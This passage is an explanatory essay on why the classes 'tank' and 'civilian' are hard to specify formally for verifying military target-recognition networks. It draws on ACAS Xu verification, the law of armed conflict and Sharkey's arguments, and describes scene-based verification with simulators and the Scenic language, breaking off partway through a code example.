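# Specifying what a target classifier must recognise: missing definitions in pixel space and verification by simulator

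## What a proof about a target classifier has to state

Target recognition is the task of identifying what kind of object, such as a tank, truck, drone or person, appears in sensor data. Armed forces have automated parts of this task for decades. The usual tool today is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights, which are adjusted by training on labelled examples. A *target classifier* is a neural network trained to take one sensor image and return a class, such as "tank" or "truck".

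The image may come from an ordinary camera, which records reflected light and needs daylight or a lamp. An infrared camera records the heat that objects give off, so it works at night, but a tank looks different when its engine is warm than when it is cold. Synthetic aperture radar sends radio pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes into a picture. It works through cloud and darkness, but the picture is a scatter of bright reflections that shifts with the viewing angle, and an untrained person often cannot tell what it shows.

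The US military is testing the Bumblebee V2, a small four-rotor drone, for use against hostile drones. *Initial Counter-Drone Technologies Deliver a Sting* (SIGNAL Magazine, 2026) describes a trial at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, on 23 April 2026. A soldier had to steer the earlier version into the other drone by hand. The V2 has three cameras and automated target recognition. Once the operator presses a button, it locks on to the enemy drone and flies the final intercept itself. *JIATF 401 evaluating production decision for air-to-air interceptor* (Roaten, 2026) reports that by 8 July the military had evaluated the V2 for nine weeks in total and was still deciding whether to send it to the next stage before production. A classifier that has to tell tanks from lorries, or soldiers from farmers, has a harder job than one that recognises drones in the air, and its mistakes kill people who should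 have been left alone.

The law of armed conflict addresses such mistakes through the *principle of distinction*: parties to a conflict may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, obliges its parties to carry out a *weapons review*, a legal examination of whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. (The United States has not ratified the protocol and reviews its weapons under its own rules.)

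A reviewer of a target classifier normally receives test results, such as the percentage of several thousand images that it classified correctly. Those results describe only the images in the test. A proof would cover every image of a stated kind, including images nobody thought to collect. That makes a proof attractive to someone who must judge whether a weapon will mistake a bus for an armoured carrier, whatever legal weight it turns out to have. But someone must first define that kind of image mathematically.

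### Three inputs and a verdict

*Formal verification* is the part of computer science that produces such proofs. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property the system should have. The verifier, a program, outputs yes if the system has the property in that environment. If it outputs no, it usually also supplies a *counterexample*, a concrete run in which the property fails.

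For a lift, the system is the control software. The environment describes what can happen to it, such as passengers pressing buttons in any order and the doors needing two seconds to close. The property is that the cabin never moves with its doors open. An engineer can turn all of this into formulas in an afternoon. If the verifier confirms the property, it holds for every sequence of button presses, including those no tester would have the patience to try. Chip designers routinely use this kind of checking. However, the result is only as reliable as the three inputs. If the engineer forgot that the doors can jam halfway, the proof is still valid, but only for a lift whose doors never jam.

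A classifier that looks at one image at a time has no memory and no sequence of events, so the property can take a simpler form. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, write it in the standard manner of program verification, with a *precondition* P on the input and a *postcondition* Q on the output. With x for the input and f for the network, the claim is:

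for all x, P(x) implies Q(x, f(x)).

Here f is the system, P is the condition that defines which inputs the claim covers, and Q is the condition that the output must meet for those inputs. P therefore serves as the environment model. A *specification* is a pair of such conditions precise enough for a machine to check.

To prove the claim, a verifier searches for a counterexample, an x for which P(x) is true and Q(x, f(x)) is false. If it can show that none exists, the claim holds for all inputs that satisfy P, even when there are infinitely many.

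### A network whose inputs have names

For some networks this works well. The best-known case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early design stored its advice in a lookup table of over two gigabytes, which raised concern about the memory available in certified avionics. Engineers explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together need less than three megabytes. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tried to prove ten properties of these prototype networks.

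Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading relative to one's own, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Two other values, the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, determine which of the 45 networks runs. The network outputs a score for each of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", which means carry on, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system selects the advice with the lowest score.

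Property 3 concerns an intruder directly ahead and flying towards one's own aircraft. In that situation the network must not advise "clear of conflict". The precondition consists of these bounds:

| Input | Bound in property 3 | In other units |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 feet | about 460 to 550 metres |
| Direction of the intruder | −0.06 to 0.06 radians | within 3.4 degrees of dead ahead |
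| Relative heading of the intruder | at least 3.10 radians | within 2.4 degrees of exactly opposite |
| Own speed | at least 980 feet per second | about 300 metres per second |
| Intruder's speed | at least 960 feet per second | about 290 metres per second |

The postcondition is that the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest of the five. Both the precondition and the postcondition are inequalities between numbers, and a pilot could read the whole precondition and judge whether it describes the danger she has in mind.

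Katz and colleagues checked property 3 on 42 of the 45 networks, leaving out the three for which the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and vertical separation would last another minute or more. The property held on all 42, and the checks took a little under eight hours of computing in total. Each network contains 300 nodes that pass a positive number on unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Once the verifier has fixed which of the two happens at every node, only linear equations and inequalities remain, and the simplex method can solve those. Trying every combination would mean solving 2 to the power of 300 cases. Their method, Reluplex, postpones the choice at each node for as long as it can, and for property 3 it needed 52,080 such choices across all 42 networks.

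The result has a small gap because the solver used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which rounds, and Katz and colleagues concede that their safeguards against rounding errors are not a guarantee.

The properties that failed are at least as instructive, because one exposed a fault in a network and another a fault in the specification. Property 8 required the network, given a large vertical separation and "weak left" as the previous advice, either to repeat that advice or to report "clear of conflict". The solver found an input for which it did neither, which confirmed a discrepancy already seen in simulations, and the remedy was to retrain the network. Property 2 required that "clear of conflict" never receive the worst score when the intruder was distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks checked, but the engineers left the networks alone. The networks strongly favour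 repeating their previous advice, which was acceptable on reflection, so the specification was wrong. People could notice this because a counterexample to property 2 consists of distances, angles and speeds, which an expert can inspect and judge.

A proof also covers only the inputs that satisfy its precondition. Headings run from −π to π, and property 3 leaves out an intruder at −3.12 radians, although it too is flying almost straight at one's own aircraft, from slightly to the other side. The speeds matter more, because the two aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, which leaves less than a second before they would meet. The strongest turn available is three degrees per second, so if they are at the same altitude, the advice to turn is correct but comes too late to help.

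Whether the aircraft miss each other depends on what happens over many rounds of advice, turning and new advice. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed that whole loop under conditions that favoured the system, with perfect sensors, instant obedience to every instruction and an intruder that flies straight. Their search usually took less than a minute to find a case in which the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other with no vertical separation. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the system turned it back towards that path.

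Proofs about single runs of the networks had not made the aircraft safe, but random testing would have been a poor way to find the problem. In encounters where the vertical separation was shrinking, Bak and Tran's simulations produced an average of 0.07 near-collisions per 1.5 million runs, so most batches of that size would have contained none.

The ACAS Xu properties are still used as a benchmark. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 186 combinations of property and network, with a limit of about two minutes each. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The tools have improved a great deal in nine years, but the user still has to supply a precondition, a postcondition and a network.

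### When the input is an image

The same competition includes VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights and an input of 150,528 pixel values. A specification for VGG-16 can have the same form as one for ACAS Xu, because a verifier accepts a lower and an upper bound on each pixel value just as it does on each of ACAS Xu's five inputs.

It is hard to know what bounds to write, because a single pixel value measures brightness at one spot in the frame and does not, on its own, indicate whether the picture shows a tank. The 70,000th value might belong to the sky in one picture and to a gun turret in the next. If the camera turns by one degree, a large share of the values change even though the tank has not. *Pixel space*, written X, is the set of all images that a sensor could deliver. At 256 brightness levels per value, the number of possible inputs to VGG-16 has more than 360,000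 digits. People can recognise the images in X that show a tank, but nobody has produced a formula for this subset, and some researchers argue that nobody can.

A reviewer concerned with distinction would want at least two claims about a target classifier:

- For all x, if x shows a tank, then f(x) is "tank".
- For all x, if x shows no military objective, then f(x) is not a target class.

The postconditions are straightforward, since a program only has to compare labels. Both preconditions are still written in English. The second is probably harder to formalise, because it has to cover school buses, tractors, ambulances, people carrying firewood and everything else that an army may not attack. In 2017, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry asked how to specify the module of a self-driving car that distinguishes humans from other objects, and they left the question open as one of the main challenges for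 the field.

Verifiers of image networks usually prove *local robustness*. The user picks one image and a small tolerance, and the verifier tries to prove that the network's label stays the same for any change to the pixel values within that tolerance. This does not supply the missing definition, because it relies on a person having already decided that the image shows a tank. The proof covers that image and its near-copies, but not a tank photographed from another side.

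As Katz and colleagues define the property, the network only has to give the same label throughout the neighbourhood, whether or not that label is right, so a classifier that answered "truck" to every image would be perfectly robust. Competition benchmarks avoid this problem by starting from images that people have labelled, but the property is still hard to prove. Ladner and colleagues report that one network, trained specially to make such proofs easier, classifies 83.54 per cent of a standard set of small test images correctly. When every pixel value may shift by up to 2/255 of its range, the share that is provably correct drops to 66.04 per cent, and the verifier reached no verdict on another 6.58 per cent after 1,000 seconds each.

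### Scenes, simulators and labels

If the pixels carry no meaning individually, one can look for the meaning a step earlier. Someone describing a photograph over the telephone would never read out brightness values. She would say that there is one tank, about 800 metres off, seen from its left side and half behind a hedge, at dusk in light rain. Each part of that description can become a setting with a name and a value: object type, distance, viewing angle, fraction hidden, time of day, rainfall. The list of settings is s, the *scene parameters*. A *simulator*, g, is a program that turns the list into an image, much as a video game draws its next frame. The classifier then does its usual work on the result:

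scene parameters s → simulator g → image x = g(s) → classifier f → label f(x)

Suppose the object type in s is "tank". The simulator renders the dusk, the hedge and the half-hidden hull as an array of pixel values. The classifier receives only that array and returns "truck". Because s includes the object type, a program can detect the error without anyone looking at the picture.

Seshia and colleagues describe the same arrangement, calling the set of all possible s the *semantic feature space* and the step from s to x *rendering*. They warn that much work remains to determine what belongs in that space and how it relates to the images.

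Specifying the property through a simulator is attractive because the precondition can use readable quantities, as with ACAS Xu. A soldier or a lawyer can read and dispute "object type is tank, distance between 500 and 1,500 metres, at most half of it hidden", and the precondition includes the correct label. But it is a precondition on s, the simulator's settings. In the field the sensor delivers only x, an image that no simulator produced and that has no accompanying settings to identify the object.

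## The view that "tank" and "civilian" cannot be defined in pixels

Guy Katz, who led the ACAS Xu proofs, later joined Ekaterina Komendantskaya in a project on what they call "the problem of the missing spec" on their Imperial College London page. They responded by looking for more properties that a verifier could prove.

Others think nobody will find a definition of "tank" or "civilian" in terms of pixels. They have good reasons, which differ for the two words. A tank has a characteristic look that nobody has managed to express as a formula. Whether someone is a civilian depends on facts that a camera does not record.

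### Attempts at a formula for "tank"

An engineer who wants a formula for the images that show a tank might start with reference photographs. An image would count as showing a tank if its pixel values were close enough to those of at least one photograph.

This fails because closeness in pixel values has little to do with what is in the picture. Suppose a camera with a 20-degree field of view produces an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the format that VGG-16 accepts. A tank seven metres long and two and a half metres high, seen from the side at 800 metres, covers about six pixels by two. Painting out the tank changes about a dozen pixels, while a cloud passing in front of the sun changes all 50,176. Measured by the sum of these changes, the tank in sunshine is closer to an empty field in sunshine than to the same tank under cloud.

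The engineer might instead describe the tank by its parts, as a tracked hull with a turret and a long gun. That description also fits a self-propelled howitzer, which is artillery, and excludes the Swedish Strv 103, a tank without a turret. A tank in a dugout may show only the top of its turret. She also has to define a track and a gun in pixel values, and a barrel that points at the camera appears as a small dark disc.

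Listing every possible view of a tank does not help much either. In one-degree steps, a tank can be seen from 360 horizontal directions and 90 angles of elevation, which makes 32,400 views. With 50 distances, ten levels of concealment and 20 lighting conditions, the number rises to 324 million, for one model of tank in one state of repair against one background. An infrared camera needs a separate set of images that accounts for how long the engine has been running, and radar needs another. Even then, the list would cover only the variations its author thought of.

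Weapon designers have mostly avoided the problem by choosing something easier to define. The International Committee of the Red Cross reviewed existing autonomous weapons in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) and found that they generally used fairly simple sensors and software to detect the signatures of pre-defined objects, such as missiles, ships, radars and tanks.

The BLU-108 relies on such a signature. It comes down by parachute and releases four warheads, each with an infrared sensor that detects hot objects and a laser that measures their profile. Sharkey (2009), in *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality*, points out that the sensors can only separate hot from cold bodies of a certain height. Over a civilian area, the warheads would destroy buses, cars and lorries. An engineer can specify "hot and of a certain height" and a machine can check it, but that condition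 does not define a tank. In Sharkey's view, the weapon is lawful only because a person decides where to drop it.

### The circle

Suppose someone found a formula T such that T(x) is true exactly when the image x shows a tank. A verifier could then try to prove that the classifier f labels x "tank" whenever T(x) is true. But a computer could also apply T directly to every image from the sensor without error, so the weapon would not need f, which can at best agree with T. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019), which presents a framework for verifying networks together with simulators, makes this point about self-driving cars, noting that anyone who could extract the number and positions of pedestrians from an image without error would already have solved the problem of safe self-driving.

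A specification is usually much easier to produce than the program, so it may seem odd that it should ever be as hard. For example, a sorting program must return its input items in ascending order. That sentence is a complete specification, without describing how to sort, and an inspector can check a sorted list by reading through it.

A classifier's output, such as the word "tank", contains no evidence that it is correct. A machine that could check whether a label was correct for an image would itself be a classifier, because it could try every label and keep the one that passed. With ten classes, this would take at most ten checks. Verification is therefore much more circular here than elsewhere in programming.

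The circle gives a good reason to expect that a usable T will be at least as hard to build as a perfect recogniser, but it does not show that T is impossible. A correct T might be too slow or too large for a weapon, and a small, fast network that provably agreed with it would then be useful. The ACAS Xu networks were candidates to replace a lookup table for that reason. One can also state T in a form that no computer can evaluate in reasonable time, such as "there is some arrangement of a tank, terrain and light for which this sensor would deliver x". A computer would have to search through all the arrangements to evaluate it.

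If T is a second, larger network, a verifier could in principle prove that the small network always agrees with it, but someone would still have to show that the larger network is right.

### One image, several objects

T can exist only if each image settles whether there is a tank in front of the sensor. Some images do not.

The width of an object in a camera image depends on its real width divided by its distance. A seven-metre tank at 800 metres and a 70-centimetre model at 80 metres therefore have the same outline, and if the model is good enough, their images can match in every pixel. Armies also build full-size decoys. Article 37 of *Additional Protocol I of 1977* (1977), published by the ICRC, lists camouflage and decoys among the ruses of war it permits.

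Let w be a situation on the ground and h(w) the image that the sensor delivers. Suppose w₁ contains a tank and w₂ a decoy, and both produce the same image, so h(w₁) = h(w₂) = x. The classifier returns the same label f(x) in both situations, so it must be wrong in one of them. This holds for every network, however much training data it has, for any formula T, and for a human analyst who sees only x.

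A real tank with its crew inside may also look exactly like one disabled by a shot through the far side. Extra sensors reduce the number of such pairs but don't eliminate them. An infrared camera will distinguish a cold inflatable decoy from a tank with its engine running, but a parked tank cools overnight, and a decoy can have a heater inside.

Mistaking a decoy for a tank wastes a missile but usually harms nobody whom the law protects. A specification could deal with decoys by counting anything that looks like a tank as a tank, but it would then define the target by its appearance rather than by what it is. That rule would also count a wreck as a tank in service, which is a more serious problem because people climb on wrecks to play or look for scrap.

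The protocol allows for cases where an object's appearance may not settle what it is. It gives medical aircraft special protection but also lets a party order them to land. Under Article 30, inspectors may then check whether the aircraft is a medical aircraft, whether it carries forbidden weapons or equipment for gathering intelligence, and whether it has flown without a required agreement. Inspectors could not settle those questions from a photograph of the aircraft in flight, however sharp it was.

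### What makes someone a civilian

Most things that look like tanks are tanks, but the facts that matter about a person are nearly always ones that an image does not show, like those the inspectors go aboard to find out. Three articles of Additional Protocol I show this.

Article 50 defines a civilian as anyone who does not belong to one of several categories: members of the armed forces, members of organised resistance groups that meet certain conditions, and inhabitants who spontaneously take up arms as an invader approaches. War correspondents and supply contractors who travel with an army are not on the list, so they are civilians. A person also counts as a civilian in case of doubt, but the article does not specify how much doubt is enough.

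Under Article 50, a person's status almost always depends on membership. The ICRC (2003) explains that a combatant's right to fight results from affiliation to a party to the conflict and is not a personal attribute. A uniform is only evidence of that affiliation. A soldier remains a combatant while swimming in a river in his shorts, and wearing an army-surplus jacket does not make a farmer one. A contractor and an army driver may have different statuses even when they wear the same overalls and sit in identical lorries in the same convoy.

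Under Article 51(3), civilians are immune from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities" (quoted in Crimes of War's *Art 51*), so their immunity depends on individual conduct. The ICRC (2006) notes that neither the Geneva Conventions nor their protocols define which conduct qualifies, although people may die as a result. A chamber of the International Criminal Court found no definition in the court's statute, other treaties or customary law, in a decision that the Case Matrix Network quotes.

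The ICRC later published guidance with three tests, and an act must meet all three. Every Casualty's *Civilians participating in hostilities* summarises two of them. The act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations or to cause death or destruction among protected people and property, and it must cause that harm directly, in one step. The third test is that the act must serve one side of the conflict to the detriment of the other.

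A man photographed digging beside a road probably meets all three tests if he is burying a bomb for the next patrol, but he meets none if he is repairing a water pipe. The image may be the same in both cases, which differ in what the hole or his bag contains, what he intends and what will happen next.

According to the Guide to Humanitarian Law, civilians who take part in hostilities remain civilians but lose their protection from attack while they are participating. Being a civilian and being protected from attack are therefore separate properties. Even if a classifier correctly labelled the man with the bomb as a civilian, that would not settle whether soldiers may shoot him. An hour later the answer may have changed, although he looks the same.

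Article 41 prohibits attacks on a person who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. A person has this status if he is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or cannot defend himself because of wounds or sickness, provided that he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. The status therefore depends on custody, intent and physical capacity.

Of these three articles, Article 41 comes closest to a visual test. It protects a person whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as out of the fight. Someone who surrenders has to express it, but the article does not prescribe a gesture. A single frame of a man with both arms in the air could show a surrender, a greeting to a friend or the start of a throw. A soldier lying face down may be unconscious or taking cover. A few seconds of video would resolve many but not all such cases.

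Some people will exploit the remaining doubt. Article 37 prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means abusing his trust that someone has legal protection. Its examples include feigning surrender, wounds or civilian status. The rule would have little point if a feigned surrender looked different from a real one.

Human Rights Watch (2012) argued against fully autonomous weapons partly on the grounds that a soldier can tell a frightened civilian from a threatening combatant only by understanding the intentions behind the person's actions.

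### Sharkey's objection

In his 2009 paper, Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, notes that a computer can carry out any procedure that someone can write in a programming language. The instruction "If civilian, do not shoot" is easy to write, but it is useful only if the computer also has a clear definition of a civilian. Sharkey finds none in the laws of war. He writes that the Geneva Convention leaves the matter to common sense and that Article 50 defines a civilian only by what a civilian is not.

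*The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (Sharkey, 2012) lists three things that robots lack: a definition of a civilian, sensors that can separate combatants from civilians, and the common sense and battlefield awareness that soldiers use when appearances are unclear. Sharkey also mentions Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles until it detects a radar signal and dives on the source unless its database lists the signal as friendly. It cannot tell whether the radar belongs to an anti-aircraft station or stands on the roof of a school. Sharkey concludes that states should ban autonomous lethal targeting. In *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* (2013), he and the sociologist Lucy Suchman repeat the point about definitions, saying that nobody has a definition of a civilian that a programmer could translate into a recognition algorithm.

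In 2009, Sharkey wrote that laboratory systems for recognising faces did not work on moving people in real time, but they do now. Hughes, a legal scholar who examined learned target recognition under the law of armed conflict, cites press reports from 2016 of algorithms that could distinguish combatants from civilians. Such algorithms can only use visible signs, such as a rifle or a uniform, and Sharkey had already argued that these can mislead. He conceded that if all combatants wore clearly marked uniforms, the problem might be no worse than with ordinary bombardment. But he was thinking of insurgencies, and his examples are children forced to carry empty rifles and insurgents burying their dead. An algorithm that recognised rifles better would be more likely to mistake those children for combatants.

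His complaint about Article 50 is weaker. A program that could recognise every combatant could recognise civilians by elimination, so a negative definition is no obstacle. Article 50 is fairly easy to program if the computer is given the person's identity and a complete register of everyone who belongs to the listed categories. A short program could then look up the name and return "combatant" or "civilian". Harpy's friend-or-foe check works in much the same way. On a battlefield, however, the program receives an image instead of a name, and most armed groups do not publish their membership.

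Sharkey also makes this point, which is the stronger half of his argument. He writes that even with a clear computational definition, the sensors would still have to supply the relevant information, and they might show little more than that something is a human being.

### Unknown, too long or not visual

The claim that "tank" and "civilian" have no definition in pixels can mean at least three things: nobody has found one yet, any correct one would be too long to write, or none can exist because the image lacks the relevant information. More research might find a missing definition, and more computing power might handle a long one, but neither can recover information that never reached the sensor.

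Nobody knows the definition of "tank" in pixels, and whether it would be too long to write is a matter of judgement. Pixel space is finite, so in principle someone could define any set of images by listing its members, but a useful definition has to be vastly shorter than such a list. Image classifiers give some idea of the length, since a trained network is a formula that approximates the boundary between classes, and VGG-16's formula includes 138 million weights. All simpler attempts have failed, which suggests that no short formula exists, but nobody has proved it.

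The third meaning applies to "tank" only in borderline cases. Most people can tell a tank from a bus in a clear photograph at close range, so the information is in the image. Decoys, scale models and wrecks are exceptions, and there are many more at long range, where the tank shrinks to a dozen pixels.

Lawyers have a paragraph-length definition of "civilian", but they disagree about parts of it. *Victim status*, on the Every Casualty website, describes two possible readings: civilians are people who are not members of the armed forces, or they are people who take no direct part in hostilities. The law is also incomplete, because it has no agreed definition of direct participation. Even if states settled these disputes, the definition would still refer to membership, conduct over time and intent. The same pixels are compatible with different answers about these, so there is no set of images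 that a formula could define as showing civilians.

Appearance is a less reliable substitute for the definition of "civilian" than for that of "tank", although a network can learn both "looks like a civilian" and "looks like a tank", and a weapon could go by either. Things that look like tanks usually are tanks, and an enemy has to build something large to fake one. A fighter can look like a civilian just by changing his shirt, and a civilian can look like a fighter because he owns a rifle or carries a long tool on his shoulder.

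### Signs with a prescribed look

Some legal categories are designed to be seen. Under Annex I of the protocol, the red cross appears on a white ground and should be visible from as many directions and as far away as possible. Under the annex as amended in 1993, the red part should also be painted over black primer, which makes it easier to recognise with infrared instruments.

A flat sign is also much easier to specify than a tank. Eight numbers are enough to describe how perspective distorts a flat shape photographed from any position. A first formula could therefore test whether some choice of those numbers makes part of the image match a red cross on white. Dirt, shadow and partial cover would complicate this. Distance is a firmer limit, because at 800 metres a cross two metres wide would cover less than two pixels in the camera from the tank example.

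In *AI in Weapons*, Scholz and Galliott propose a "minimally just" weapon that relies on such signs. It would leave the choice of target to people and check only for things that nobody may attack. If it unexpectedly detected a protected symbol, a protected site or a signal of surrender in the target area, it would abort the strike. They give the example of a missile strike on a Red Cross facility, which such a weapon might have prevented. They contrast this with a "maximally just" system, which would work out whether an attack was permissible overall, including whether the harm to civilians was proportionate. They regard that as a distant goal.

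This is a good reply to the claim that no useful requirement can be written without a definition of "civilian". The software would not have to recognise civilians, and a mistake caused by a false emblem would usually mean a missed attack rather than a doctor's death. The reply does not answer the objection about civilians in general, because most of them, such as a family in a car, carry no emblem for the software to detect.

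The emblem is also only evidence of protection. Under Annex I, its rules do not in themselves create a right to protection, which depends on what the unit or vehicle is and does. A lorry full of ammunition may carry a red cross, and a field hospital may have lost its flag. Scholz and Galliott anticipate false emblems. They note that misuse is illegal and suggest checking suspicious sightings against the Red Cross's own information, which might even expose whoever is using a false emblem. They also restrict the software to emblems that the attack's planners did not expect, so the weapon carries on if the planners already know about an emblem and have decided that it is false. That seems sensible, but it leaves the question of status to people with information from outside the image.

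An enemy might also alter the emblem so that software misreads it. Scholz and Galliott discuss an experiment in which markings that resembled ordinary wear made a classifier read every altered stop sign as a speed limit sign. Another group ran the same signs through a detector, which first has to find the sign in the scene, and the detector recognised all of them. Scholz and Galliott conclude that it is hard to imagine a trick that works at every angle and distance, but they call for further research. These two road sign tests are weak evidence of how a weapon would perform against an enemy trying to deceive it.

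Their proposal also mentions surrender beacons, and Sharkey raised the possibility of radio tags for combatants. Both would give sensors a signal to detect in place of a fact they cannot observe. States could agree to create more such signals. The signals would help only where people carried the devices and used them honestly, and insurgents who hide among civilians have strong reasons not to.

### Soldiers and learned recognisers

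No person can define "civilian" in pixels, yet the law still applies to soldiers, so it would be strange to demand such a definition from a machine.

This has some force as a reply to Sharkey's call for a ban, because the law does not require anyone to possess a formula. Article 41 depends on what an attacker should recognise in the circumstances, and Article 50 sets out what he should assume when he is in doubt. These rules allow for observers who make mistakes, as humans do even when they can watch for some time. Sharkey himself describes how the operators of a CIA drone in Afghanistan in 2002 mistook a man for Osama bin Laden and fired a missile. It killed three people, reportedly local men looking for scrap metal.

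A soldier, however, can wait, shout a warning, ask a villager or call his headquarters, and each of these may reveal facts about membership or intent that no picture contains. A machine with video and access to intelligence reports could do some of this too, so the comparison counts only against a classifier that receives one image and returns one word. Sharkey adds that a soldier, unlike a machine, can be held responsible for a mistake.

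More importantly, the reply does not help with verification. Armies do not prove mathematically how soldiers will behave. They train, test and supervise them, and put some of them on trial. If a target classifier should be treated the same way, its developers will have to rely on tests and supervision, and will still lack a proof.

Machine learning is a more direct answer to Sharkey's premise that a programmer must spell out every element of a procedure, because engineers use it when they cannot do that. Networks recognise cats very well, although nobody wrote down what a cat looks like. Engineers can therefore build a good tank classifier without defining "tank" in pixels, but they would need such a definition to prove the classifier correct.

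Training also requires someone to know the correct label for each image. For tanks, this is manageable, because developers can photograph vehicles, decoys and wrecks on a test range, where they know what each one is. Labelling civilians correctly requires information from outside the image. People who record war casualties have to establish each victim's status by finding out who the person was and what he or she was doing. If developers instead pay annotators to mark the civilians in pictures, the network learns which people look like civilians to those annotators.

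Test results can hide annotators' mistakes. If the same annotators also labelled the test images, a network that copied their judgements perfectly would score 100 per cent, even if they had mistaken fighters in civilian clothes for farmers. Hughes warns more generally that learned algorithms can appear to work as intended when they do not. He concludes that fully autonomous weapons should not rely on them for target recognition unless they can understand context and explain their results, although he accepts that a few very narrow uses could be lawful.

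## The view that requirements should be stated for scenes and whole systems

Engineers can often write down what the machine around a classifier must do, even though nobody can write "tank" as a formula over pixels. For example, a driverless car must stop before it hits something, however its software labels it, and engineers can express that requirement in terms of distances and speeds. Such a *system-level requirement* applies to the behaviour of the whole machine, not to the network inside it.

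Sanjit Seshia's group at the University of California, Berkeley, has worked on this approach since 2016. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia and colleagues accept that a formal specification of a learned component may be impossible to write, but think it may also be unnecessary. They suggest that engineers instead specify the end-to-end behaviour of the system, or of some part of it that they can describe precisely. The group's later tools look for failures by varying the scene instead of the pixels.

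### Braking for anything

Their standard example is an automatic emergency brake. A camera on the car sends images to a network that detects objects, a controller works the brakes according to the network's output, and the car's movement changes the next image. In their survey of specifications, Seshia and colleagues state the requirement in *signal temporal logic*, a notation for claims about quantities that change over time:

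G [ the car is moving ⇒ distance(car, object) > Δ ]

G means "at every moment of the run", the arrow means "implies", and Δ is a minimum distance that the engineer chooses, for example 2.5 metres. The formula does not refer to images, networks or kinds of object. A simulator can evaluate it because the simulator stores the position of everything in the scene. On a real road, a laser rangefinder can measure the distance instead.

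The requirement also separates harmless mistakes from dangerous ones. If the network labels a van "lorry", the car brakes anyway. If it misses a cyclist in one frame and detects her in the next, the delay is a fraction of a second and rarely matters. If it misses her in every frame until she is three metres away, the car will probably violate the requirement. A count of wrong labels would treat mislabelling the van as being as serious as missing the cyclist.

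One drawback of a system-level requirement is that it does not divide neatly into one requirement for each part. A cautious controller can make up for a poor network, and a hasty one can cause the system to fail even with a good network, so engineers who replace either part have to test the whole system again. Seshia and colleagues concede that large systems need modular reasoning, which checks the parts separately. They have derived constraints on the network's inputs from the braking requirement, but they describe these as guidance on where to search for failures, not as a specification of the network.

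### Similar scenes, similar answers

Engineers still want to test the network by itself, and for that purpose Seshia and colleagues propose *semantic robustness*. Written with the scene parameters s, the simulator g and the classifier f, the definition is:

for all s and s′, if s ≈ s′, then f(g(s)) ≈ f(g(s′)).

The sign ≈ means "is similar to", so similar scenes must get similar outputs. Local robustness compares pixel values, which a passing cloud changes throughout the image. Among the scene parameters, the cloud changes only the light, so semantic robustness requires the classifier's output to stay similar.

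Whoever writes the requirement has to decide which scenes count as similar, which is difficult if "similar outputs" means "the same label". Suppose a tank stands behind a hedge and the hidden fraction rises from zero to 100 per cent in steps of one percentage point. Each scene is similar to the next, so the classifier must give all 101 of them the same label. But the last image is identical to one of a hedge with nothing behind it, so a classifier that correctly labels the visible tank would also have to label an empty hedge "tank". The writer therefore has to end the range earlier, for example when the tank is half hidden, and treat a change of object type as a large change, however alike the two objects look.

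Like local robustness, this property does not require the label to be correct. It becomes useful once the scene parameters also supply the correct label.

### A language for scenes

Scene parameters need limits, but limits alone don't ensure sensible scenes. If a program placed 12 cars at random within a rectangle, some would face sideways and others would overlap. *Scenic* (Fremont, Yue and colleagues, 2019) introduced a programming language for describing scenes that make sense. A *scenario program* in this language defines a probability distribution over scenes, and each run samples one scene from it.

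The basic unit in Scenic is the object, such as a car, which belongs to a class with default properties. In the library used for the experiments, a car by default stands at a random point on a road and faces the direction of traffic. The user overrides these defaults with *specifiers*, short phrases such as "left of spot by 0.5" or "facing 20 deg", which can be combined in any order. Scenic works out which properties depend on others. For example, the position of a car placed half a metre left of the kerb depends on the car's width, which depends on its model.

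In Scenic, the user can replace any number with a distribution, such as a range in which every value is equally likely. She can also add hard constraints, which must hold in every scene, and soft constraints, which hold with at least a specified probability. By default, Scenic adds hard constraints that objects must lie inside the simulated area, must not overlap, and must be in view of the camera, but the user can switch these off.

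To produce a scene, Scenic makes all the random choices in the program and then checks the constraints. If one fails, it discards the scene and starts again, which is called *rejection sampling*. A badly written program could make it retry forever, but Fremont and colleagues report that every reasonable program they wrote needed at most a few hundred attempts, which took seconds. Scenic also rules out some choices before sampling. For instance, if a car must fit on the road, Scenic doesn't try positions at the edge.

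### A tank by the trees

The following illustrative program uses an invented library to describe an armoured vehicle near a treeline with a civilian truck close by. The notation follows the later version of the language that *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes.

```
1  model field_library
2  param time = Range(5, 21)
3  param weather = Uniform('clear', 'overcast', 'rain')
4  ego = Camera at (0, 0), facing 0 deg, with viewDistance 1500
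5  spot = OrientedPoint on visible treeline
6  tank = ArmouredVehicle left of spot by Range(0, 5), facing Range(0, 360) deg
7  truck = CivilianTruck on visible road
8  require (distance from tank to truck) < 40
9  require[0.3] (distance from ego to tank) > 800
```

| Line | What it fixes | What it leaves to chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The terrain, its roads and treeline, and the classes of object available | Nothing |
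| 2 | A time between 5 a.m. and 9 p.m. | The exact time |
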